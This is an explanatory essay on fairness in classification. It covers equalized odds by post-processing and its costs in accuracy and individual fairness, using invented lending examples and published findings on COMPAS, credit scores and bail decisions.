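# Equalized odds by post-processing: its costs in accuracy and individual fairness, and whether it yields a fair outcome

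## Group fairness, individual fairness and accuracy: the definitions

Equalized odds is a fairness standard for classifiers, the statistical models that banks, courts and employers use to sort people into two classes, such as those to release and those to detain. A classifier meets the standard when it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every protected group, meaning a set of people who share an attribute such as race or sex. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the standard and gave a way to meet it by post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's outputs by group without changing the model itself. Researchers in educational testing had worked with closely related ideas in the 1960s and 1970s. Post-processing takes little computation and works on any model, but people disagree about how much it reduces accuracy and individual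 fairness, and about whether the result is fair.

Most of the definitions behind that disagreement fit on one invented bank.

### A bank with two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply for the same loan, and we know whether each of them would repay it, including those the bank turns away.

| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
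|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 480 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| Refused | 120 | 280 | 160 | 540 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

Repaying is the positive outcome here. The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the bank accepts (480 of 600 in Group A), and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it accepts (120 of 400). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct.

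| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |

The bank's decisions are almost equally accurate for both groups, but a good borrower from Group B has a 40% chance of being refused, compared with 20% for one from Group A.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means equal acceptance rates across groups. The bank misses it by 30 points. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates: people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they come from. Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. With Ŷ for the decision, Y for the outcome and G for the group, equalized odds is the condition

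Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0,

and equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1.

An inaccurate classifier can satisfy equalized odds. A bank that lends to everyone does so, for example, because its true and false positive rates are 100% in both groups. Designers therefore look for the most accurate classifier among those that satisfy equalized odds. Equalizing rates also doesn't necessarily help anyone. The bank in the example could reach equal opportunity by approving 80 more good borrowers in Group B, or by refusing 120 more good borrowers in Group A. Making one group worse off without making the other better off is called levelling down.

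With a perfect predictor, the bank approves exactly the 600 and the 400 applicants who would repay. True positive rates are 100% and false positive rates are zero in both groups, so equalized odds holds, as it does for any perfect predictor. Acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, so statistical parity fails, and the bank could restore it only by making at least 200 deliberate mistakes among the 2,000 applicants. Hardt and colleagues count this against statistical parity. They also object that a firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match.

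The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reports an argument for statistical parity, that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or regulation may call for proportional acceptance, but hard to justify in predicting crime.

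### Similar people, similar chances

All of these standards compare averages, so the table would look the same whether the bank chose its 480 approvals from the 600 good borrowers in Group A by merit, by lottery or by surname.

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions or similar chances. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed it as a Lipschitz condition, which is a mathematician's term for a limit on how steeply a function may change. Write p(x) for the chance that applicant x gets the loan, and d(x, y) for the distance between applicants x and y, a number close to zero when the two are alike in the respects that matter for lending. Then for every pair of applicants

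|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where L is a fixed constant. Take L = 1 and two applicants at a distance of 0.05. If one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have between 65% and 75%.

With a hard cut-off, every applicant's chance of approval is either 0 or 1. If two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of the line, their chances differ by the maximum amount and the inequality fails. Dwork and colleagues use randomized classifiers, which can let the chance of approval rise gradually instead.

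Someone has to choose the distance d and decide, for example, whether a gap in employment or a different postcode should put two applicants further apart. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would typically impose the distance or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give this difficulty as the reason why individual fairness has been less common than group fairness in applied work. Checking equalized odds, by comparison, requires only the eight counts in the bank's table.

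### The most accurate classifier, and three places to intervene

Most classifiers start from a score. A bank, for example, might estimate the probability that an applicant will repay from their income, debts and payment history, and lend to applicants whose score is above a threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it accepts more good borrowers and more bad ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. Each group has its own curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same two rates, and so the same point on the plot.

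The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate classifier for a given set of features. It accepts a person when the probability of a positive outcome, given those features, exceeds one half. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold moves. In the lending example in *Classification*, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes mistakes, because two people with identical features can behave differently and no rule based on those features can tell them apart. When base rates differ between groups, its error rates will generally differ too. Equalized odds can therefore reduce accuracy, because a designer who requires equal error rates usually has to give up the most accurate rule.

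Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not ensure fairness, because many innocuous features correlate slightly with sex or race, and a model with enough of them can reconstruct the missing column. Designers who want a model to meet a particular fairness standard therefore intervene at one of three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting records. In-processing builds the fairness condition into training. Post-processing changes the outputs of the finished model, typically with a different threshold for each group, and is often the only option for someone who has bought a model and cannot retrain it. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 review that counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

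### Calibration and the COMPAS dispute

A score is calibrated by group if, within each group, the share of people who turn out positive matches the score. For example, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in every group. The nearest counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to turn out positive in every group. The invented bank satisfies predictive parity because 80% of approved borrowers repay in both groups (480 of 600 in Group A and 240 of 300 in Group B). However, good borrowers in Group B are still refused at twice the rate of those in Group A.

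That combination is no accident of the chosen numbers. Chouldechova derives an identity that holds within any group, here written in terms of the true positive rate (TPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR,

where FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who are positive. If two groups have the same PPV and different base rates, an imperfect classifier cannot give them the same true and false positive rates. Suppose the bank raised Group B to Group A's rates of 80% and 30%. It would then approve 320 people in Group B who repay and 180 who default, and PPV there would fall from 80% to 64%.

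Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding theorem for scores. If a score is calibrated within each group, the groups can have equal average scores among the positives and equal average scores among the negatives only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Even if these fairness conditions need only hold approximately, the data must come close to one of those two cases. The conflict applies only within a single score or a single set of decisions. In post-processing, a bank can therefore keep a calibrated score on file and apply different thresholds to it by group, so that the decisions satisfy equalized odds but lose predictive parity.

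The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Here "positive" means rearrested, so a false positive hurts the defendant, the reverse of the loan example. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

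Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, replied a few months later that this was the wrong test. Using the same data, they compared people with the same rating. In the low-risk category, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest; in the medium category, 53% and 56%; in the high category, 73% and 75%. Each rating therefore corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate for both races. Northpointe made a similar argument based on predictive parity.

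Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Chouldechova points out that with base rates so far apart, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cut-off where predictive parity held. Her equation does not determine whether a court should prefer predictive parity or equal error rates.

### Recorded labels and true labels

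Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used data on arrests as a stand-in for reoffending. Such data record a person who commits a crime but isn't caught as not having reoffended. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the rate of this error will differ between them. Flores and colleagues themselves wrote that racial differences in rearrest reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour.

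The recorded label is the outcome written in the data, and the true label is the outcome the data collectors meant to capture. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, make the same distinction for features as well as outcomes. For example, a college may want to admit applicants with grit but have only their scores on a questionnaire about grit. They argue that nearly every method for fair classification makes an unstated assumption about how closely such measurements match what they are meant to measure.

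Two kinds of bias in recorded data matter for the rest of the subject. Label bias means that recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give the example of an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need, in a system that had historically spent less on black patients than on others with the same needs. Selection bias means that some combinations of group and label are over- or under-represented. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's fraud data drew heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people who did the same thing. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes another selection problem, in which the outcome becomes visible only after a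 favourable decision. Lenders have this problem, so the invented bank would never learn how its 1,100 refused applicants would have behaved.

Accuracy and fairness are both normally computed on recorded labels, because no others exist, so errors in the labels can distort both. Suppose the records behind the loan table wrongly list one in four of Group B's good borrowers, picked at random, as defaulters. The bank's decisions stay the same, but Group B's measured base rate drops from 40% to 30%, its accuracy drops from 78% to 76%, and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 17%, which makes the gap with Group A look smaller than it is. The true positive rate stays at 60%. Predicting the recorded labels perfectly is also less desirable than it sounds, because a perfect predictor of arrests would satisfy equalized odds exactly, however unfairly police had made the arrests.

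### Four views and four points of dispute

Hardt and colleagues hold that a decision maker should correct a trained model until its error rates are equal across groups, which shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the party that can improve the model. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel reject this goal. They argue that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard and will produce unequal error rates whenever risk is distributed differently across groups. Dwork and colleagues object to group equality itself as a standard, because a classifier can achieve statistical parity and still treat individuals in a blatantly unfair way.

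The remaining view assumes that the training data are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study recovery, which means using biased data to learn the classifier that is optimal on the fair distribution. The fair distribution is the distribution of features, groups and true labels before bias entered. They prove that an equal opportunity constraint can achieve recovery under certain conditions, and that equalized odds does so in fewer cases. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends this result and contrasts it with the general belief that fairness constraints reduce accuracy.

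These views collide on four points:

- how much accuracy equal error rates cost in practice, and how much of that cost comes from post-processing in particular;
- whether a decision maker can equalize error rates without treating similar people differently;
- whether equalized odds, imposed on biased data, produces the fair outcome;
- whether real data, which contain only recorded labels, could show that it had.

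## The case for correcting a trained model to equal error rates

A model tends to predict least accurately for the groups with the least training data. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, describes a group that supplies little training data and differs from the general population in ways that matter for the prediction. A lender's model might flag too many people in that group as high risks even though they go on to repay. *Classification* adds the worry that the groups with higher error rates are often those that society has mistreated in the past, so the model's mistakes add to an existing harm.

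Under the post-processing that Hardt and colleagues propose, the adjusted decision can depend only on the model's output, the person's group and chance. To set up the adjustment, the decision maker needs only aggregate data on past outputs, groups and outcomes, and doesn't have to look at the features.

A lender that has bought a score and cannot retrain it can therefore use the method. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt describe this situation as common in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a companion page to the original paper. The method has since become a standard tool, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), and software packages include it. Working from totals also helps with privacy. Hardt and colleagues note that a firm could make the adjustment under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal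 very little about any one person. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) later found the method stable on artificial data produced under that guarantee.

### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the model's only output is "accept" or "refuse". In each group, the decision maker then has two numbers to choose: p, the chance of acceptance for someone the model would accept, and q, the chance of acceptance for someone the model would refuse. Leaving the model alone means p = 1 and q = 0. If the model's true and false positive rates in the group are TPR and FPR, the adjusted rates are

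new TPR = TPR × p + (1 − TPR) × q

new FPR = FPR × p + (1 − FPR) × q.

On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, the points the group can reach by varying p and q are exactly those in a four-sided region. One corner is (0, 0), where the decision maker refuses everyone, and the opposite corner is (1, 1), where the decision maker accepts everyone. The other two corners are the model's own rates, (FPR, TPR), and the rates that result from reversing every decision, (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). The region fills the whole square if the model predicts perfectly, and shrinks to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) if the model is no better than guessing.

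Equalized odds requires both groups to end at the same point, which must therefore lie where their two regions overlap. To find the best such point, the decision maker puts a cost on each kind of mistake and solves a linear programme, meaning a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear. As Hardt and colleagues write it, the programme has four unknown probabilities and two equations:

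minimise the expected cost of mistakes, subject to

new TPR in Group A = new TPR in Group B,

new FPR in Group A = new FPR in Group B,

with p and q in each group between 0 and 1.

In a new example, a different bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group would repay. The bank's model has a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, but its true positive rate is 0.8 in Group A and 0.5 in Group B. The bank wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts false positives and false negatives equally.

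With half of each group repaying, accuracy is ½ + ½ × (TPR − FPR), so the bank wants the difference between the two rates to be large. From the formulas above, the adjusted difference is 0.6 × (p − q) in Group A and 0.3 × (p − q) in Group B. Group B's difference can't exceed 0.3, and under equalized odds Group A's must be the same. The best the bank can do is to leave Group B alone, with p = 1 and q = 0, and bring Group A to the same point. That requires

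0.8p + 0.2q = 0.5 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2,

which gives p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. The bank has to hold a lottery in Group A. It refuses 40% of the applicants whom the model predicts will repay, and it approves 10% of those whom the model predicts will default.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who repay | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| Loans to people who default | 100 | 100 | 100 |
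| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% | 65% |

The bank has to approve 50 predicted defaulters in Group A, 40 of whom do default, because it can't match both of Group B's error rates by refusals alone. If it only refused people, Group A's false positive rate would have dropped to 12.5% by the time its true positive rate fell to 50%, while Group B's false positive rate is 20%. Overall, Group A loses 150 good loans and Group B gains nothing, so the adjustment is a case of levelling down.

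The answer also depends on base rates and costs. If only 20% of each group would repay, a bank that refused everyone would be right 80% of the time, compared with 74% at the point in the table, and the solution to the linear programme would be to refuse everyone. Sometimes several sets of probabilities are equally good, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out, and the bank has to pick one.

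### Adjusting a score

A score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so a decision maker who has the score can usually do better. Each threshold on the score gives a point on the group's ROC curve. If the two groups' curves cross, the decision maker can equalize their error rates by using the crossing point, with a different threshold for each group. However, the curves may meet only at the two ends, where the decision maker accepts everyone or no one, and any other crossing point may be a poor trade-off.

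Hardt and colleagues get around this with a lottery between two thresholds. Suppose the bank settles on a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70%, a point that lies on Group B's curve, so that Group B needs only one threshold. The score predicts better in Group A. A threshold of 700 gives rates of 10% and 60% there, and a threshold of 600 gives 40% and 90%, but no single threshold gives exactly 20% and 70%. If the bank applies the 600 threshold to a random third of Group A and the 700 threshold to everyone else, the averages come out right:

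false positive rate: ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%

true positive rate: ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 60% = 70%.

Everyone in Group A with a score above 700 gets a loan, everyone below 600 is turned down, and an applicant with a score of 650 has a one-in-three chance of getting a loan.

With lotteries, a classifier can give a group any pair of true and false positive rates between the diagonal and the group's ROC curve. Two groups can share only the points that lie under both curves, so the lower curve limits the true positive rate at each false positive rate. The adjusted classifier's performance therefore depends on what the paper calls the "minimum performance among all protected groups".

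Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because it requires only equal true positive rates. The bank can pick a point at the same height on each group's curve, using one threshold per group and no lottery. It also still benefits from its better predictions in Group A, where it can accept the same share of good borrowers with fewer defaults.

### When the adjusted classifier is close to the best

Hardt and colleagues prove that building equalized odds into training does no better than post-processing a model trained without it, if the model's score is Bayes-optimal. Here that means the score equals the true probability of a positive outcome given all of a person's features and their group.

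Post-processing an optimal score can match any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, including the best one. To prove this, we can take any such classifier and, before it decides about a person, replace that person's features with those of someone drawn at random from the same group with the same optimal score. Both people have the same probability of a positive outcome, so the swap changes neither the error rates in any group nor the expected cost. The new procedure uses only the score, the group and chance, so it is a form of post-processing.

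Real scores are only approximations. Call the real score R and the optimal one R\*. Among the positives in Group A, compare the share of people whose R is above some threshold with the share whose R\* is above it. Do the same for the negatives in Group A and for both kinds of people in Group B, at every threshold, and let d be the largest gap. Then the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds and comes from post-processing R has

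expected cost ≤ lowest possible expected cost under equalized odds + 2√2 × d.

This holds because two scores with a small d have ROC curves that lie close together, so the overlap of the regions under R contains a point near the best point under R\*. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss is the error rate. Since 2√2 is about 2.83, a d of 0.01 guarantees an error rate within 2.8 percentage points of the best possible, but a d of 0.1 guarantees only that it is within 28 points, which is not much use.

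The guarantee requires that the cost of a mistake be bounded and that the score be close to optimal in each group separately, among both positives and negatives. A score that is excellent for the majority but poor for a small group does not qualify. R\* uses group membership, so a score built without it may not be close to R\*. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the decision maker knows the error rates exactly, whereas a real bank estimates them from a sample. The theorem formally covers the yes-or-no model in the worked example too, as a score with only two values, but such a score is usually so far from R\* that the guarantee is of little use.

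Since R\* is unknown, nobody can measure d directly. *Classification* relies on what it calls the conventional wisdom that some models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees (which add together the outputs of many small trees), are often nearly Bayes-optimal on tables with many more rows than columns. When they are, adjusting their thresholds would be nearly optimal.

Even then, the guarantee is only relative to other classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues say that the adjusted classifier may still perform poorly in absolute terms, and may perform much worse than the original model. They also warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. They do not treat equal error rates as proof of fairness, partly because they show that situations with quite different causes can produce identical statistics. They recommend the standard as a way to find and measure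 problems that need closer study.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to American credit scores to see what equal error rates would cost a lender. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which used a national sample of 301,536 credit records from the credit agency TransUnion as of June 2003. About a fifth of the people in the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts.

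The Federal Reserve describes the scores as TransRisk scores, which come from a proprietary TransUnion model. Hardt and colleagues call them FICO scores, after the best-known American credit score. The scores predict whether a person will fall seriously behind on at least one existing account. The Federal Reserve counted a person as "bad" if, within 18 months, any account was at least 90 days late or ended in bankruptcy, repossession or collection. Information on race came mainly from applications for Social Security cards. Before 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of the later categories some of those applicants would have chosen.

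Hardt and colleagues worked from summaries of these data: the number of people in each of four racial groups, the distribution of each group's scores, and the share of people at each score who did not default. They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Lending to someone who defaults costs this lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They then found the most profitable way to follow each of five rules.

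| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Use the most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accept the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in every group | 80.2% |
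| Statistical parity | Accept the same share of every group | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, black people who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters did. Statistical parity reversed the imbalance. Equal opportunity removed it at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what statistical parity cost.

Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of its profit, more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the score predicted default best among white people. The lender can use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but equalized odds requires it to treat every group as if the score were only as accurate as it is for the group where it works worst. The lender also becomes more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

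These percentages describe an imaginary lender. The default measure counts a default on any of a person's accounts, and the risk on a single new loan at the 620 cut-off was much lower, about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it brings out the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity. *Classification* returns to the same data, counting 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome, of whom 133,165 were white and 18,274 black. It leaves out the profit figures because the assumed cost of a bad loan is arbitrary and because summary data allow only a change of thresholds. A lender who could retrain the score for each rule might lose less.

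### Who pays for poor prediction

A lender that simply maximises profit has little reason to study a small group. If its model can't identify the good borrowers there, it rejects most of them and loses little business, but each of them loses a loan. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds changes this, because poor prediction in one group, however small, worsens the lender's results in every group. The lender can recover only by predicting better. This moves what they call the "burden of uncertainty" to the decision maker, who, unlike the applicant, can collect more data. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor, so the lender keeps gaining as its predictions improve.

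The worked example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the bank improved its model until Group B's rates matched Group A's original 0.8 and 0.2. Without any fairness rule, overall accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 80%. Under equalized odds it would rise from 65% to 80%, twice as much. If Group B made up only 10% of applicants, the gain would be 1.5 points without the rule and still 15 points with it. Improving the model for Group A alone would gain the bank nothing under equalized odds, because Group A would still have to match Group B's rates.

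Mathematical models of firms support the same conclusion. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, show that when a firm sets each group's threshold separately, errors in the disadvantaged group's data don't affect its decisions about the other group. If the disadvantaged group is small, the firm has little reason to pay for better data. A fairness rule ties the thresholds together, so the errors harm decisions about both groups and the firm gains more from correcting them. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) gives an example that uses a different definition of fairness. A portal can identify the one good candidate from the majority but has no information about which minority candidate is good. If it has to rank fairly, it gains much more from getting that information. Neither result is evidence about what real firms have done.

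The example gives less support to the claim that the decision maker bears the cost. The bank loses the profit on 150 good loans in Group A, but 150 would-be borrowers also lose those loans. A good borrower in Group B has the same 50% chance of a loan before and after the adjustment. Group B gains nothing until the bank improves its predictor, which the adjustment itself does not require.

Equal opportunity can do better for Group B. With the same figures, the solution with the fewest mistakes leaves decisions for Group A unchanged and approves 60% of the people in Group B whom the model would refuse. Good borrowers in Group B then have the same 80% chance of approval as those in Group A, and the bank bears the cost of its poor predictions, lending to 340 defaulters in Group B instead of 100. This fits Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal opportunity treats poorly predicted groups better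 than well predicted ones. But if a default costs the bank just 10% more than a missed good loan, the cheapest way to equalize true positive rates is to refuse 37.5% of the people in Group A whom the model would accept, and Group B again gains nothing.

The credit data are more encouraging than the example. Within each racial group, the average threshold under equalized odds lay between the profit-maximising threshold and the one required for statistical parity. For black applicants, it was lower than the profit-maximising threshold. A lender with a full range of scores can adjust a group's error rates by changing its threshold, whereas the yes-or-no model in the example can only be adjusted by randomising some decisions.

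Not every lender can respond to the incentive. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend the method to organisations that have no control over the score, and also say it puts the burden on whoever created the score. A lender that buys its score from another company loses the profit and can only press that supplier for a better product or find another one. Some of the missing information may not exist yet. The Federal Reserve found that black people, younger people and residents of poorer areas were less likely to have a credit score, and a lender can't quickly make up for a short credit history.

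Hardt and colleagues advise using post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option. But if the bank has no way to improve its predictions for Group B, the incentive can't lead to better ones, and Group A's losses in the example are permanent. The argument supports requiring equal error rates better than it supports the lottery. A regulator could impose the requirement, and a bank could use the lottery to comply while it gathered better data. *Classification* suggests the milder step of measuring and reporting error rates by group, which could also push firms to improve, without anyone losing a loan to a lottery. *Classification* also questions whether a firm that can't improve its predictions for a group should be using machine learning for those decisions.

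## The case that equal error rates cost accuracy and are the wrong target

In their guarantee, Hardt and colleagues compare a post-processed classifier with other classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, while critics of equal error rates compare it with the most accurate classifier of any kind. They argue that requiring equal error rates adds mistakes, and that it would be the wrong goal even if it added none.

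### One threshold or two

Suppose a bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, r, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The Bayes-optimal rule is to accept everyone with r above 0.5, whatever their group. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold changes, but it is still the same for everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a court that values preventing a violent crime at twice the harm of detaining someone. That court should detain any defendant with at least a 50% chance of committing a violent crime.

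Departing from the bank's single-threshold rule adds mistakes. If an applicant would repay with probability r, accepting them is wrong with probability 1 − r and refusing them is wrong with probability r. Reversing the rule's decision therefore adds |2r − 1| expected mistakes, which is 0.1 when r is 0.55 and 0.8 when r is 0.9. If the rule already satisfies a fairness constraint, imposing that constraint does not reduce accuracy. Otherwise the bank has to reverse some decisions, and accuracy falls.

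The cheapest decisions to reverse are those near the threshold. To equalize acceptance rates, the bank turns away the least promising people it would have accepted in one group, and accepts the most promising people it would have refused in the other. It ends up with a separate threshold for each group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived this rule, including for cases where the rates need only be roughly equal. For two groups of the same size, statistical parity gives

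accept in Group A if r > 0.5 + s,

accept in Group B if r > 0.5 − s,

where s grows with the strictness of the constraint. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further. By the formula in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021), the threshold for a group that makes up 10% of applicants moves nine times as far as the threshold for the other 90%.

Equal opportunity also gives each group a single threshold, but the correction multiplies r instead of adding to it. If the groups contain equal numbers of good borrowers, a threshold of 0.6 in Group A corresponds to one of about 0.43 in Group B. Equalized odds imposes two conditions, so the bank will usually also need Hardt and colleagues' lottery between thresholds. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold corrections to several protected attributes.

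Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for Group A and 0.4 for Group B, and 100 applicants from Group A have r = 0.55 while 100 from Group B have r = 0.45. With a single threshold of 0.5, the bank would accept the Group A applicants, refuse the Group B applicants, and expect 110 of the 200 decisions to be correct. With separate thresholds, it would refuse the Group A applicants and accept the Group B applicants, even though those from Group A are ten percentage points more likely to repay, and it would expect 90 correct decisions.

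Accuracy falls slowly when the thresholds first move and faster as they move further. Suppose that 1% of each group falls in every one-point band of r around the middle of the scale. Moving one group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other's to 0.4 reverses 10% of decisions and adds an average of 0.1 mistakes per reversal, so accuracy drops by one point. Moving them to 0.7 and 0.3 doubles both the number of reversals and the average mistakes added by each, so accuracy drops by four points. Menon and Williamson prove that, for constraints on the difference between two groups' rates, the loss of accuracy always grows at a steady or increasing rate as the constraint tightens. They also show that the loss depends on how closely the features that predict the outcome match those that predict group membership. If the two sets of features have little in common, even a strict constraint may not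 reduce accuracy.

### A minimum number of mistakes under statistical parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies statistical parity, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

False positives push the number of acceptances in a group above the number of positives, and false negatives pull it below. The gap between a group's acceptance rate and its base rate therefore can't be larger than its error rate. Write a for the acceptance rate that both groups share, and b with a subscript for each group's base rate. Then

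error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |b_A − a| + |a − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

The last step holds because going from one base rate to the other by way of a can't be shorter than going directly.

Under statistical parity, if the base rates are 60% and 40%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. More data or a better model would not help. This bound is the highest that holds in every case. For example, if everyone in Group A is positive and no one in Group B is, a bank that accepts everyone satisfies statistical parity and is wrong only about Group B, so the error rates add up to 100 points, exactly the difference in base rates. However, the bound ignores the sizes of the groups. With base rates of 60% and 40%, if Group B makes up 10% of applicants and the bank makes all its mistakes there, its overall error rate can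 be as low as 2%.

Equalized odds has no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. Its cost comes from imperfect prediction. A designer who wants both standards is in a worse position. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, when base rates differ, removing group information from a model's features both overall and within each outcome class removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. The reason is easy to see for yes-or-no decisions. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their acceptance rates differ by

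(b_A − b_B) × (TPR − FPR).

When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds selects both groups at the same rate only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than guessing.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated what a court deciding whom to detain before trial would lose under several fairness constraints. They used ProPublica's data from Broward County, keeping 3,377 black and white defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two full years outside custody without such an arrest.

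The researchers trained their own risk model on all the available features except race. Given one random person who was later arrested for violence and one who was not, it ranked the first as riskier 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. They then imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each constraint, they found the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime, and compared the result with that of a single threshold that also detained 30%. They averaged their estimates over 100 random splits of the data, each time fitting the model on 70% of defendants and measuring the effects on the rest.

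| Constraint | What must be equal across races | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Detention rate | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Detention rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, a court that equalized false positive rates would detain about 42 low-risk people, meaning people whom a court with a single threshold would release. Because the number of detainees is fixed, it would release the same number of higher-risk people in their place.

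However, the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The study did not test equalized odds. But equalized odds requires equal false positive rates, so with the same risk scores and the same number of detainees, it would have raised estimated violent crime by at least 7%. All of these figures estimate, for one county, how much more violent crime released defendants would commit than under the single threshold. The figure for conditional statistical parity also depends heavily on the researchers' choice of prior convictions as the one legitimate reason for detaining more of one group.

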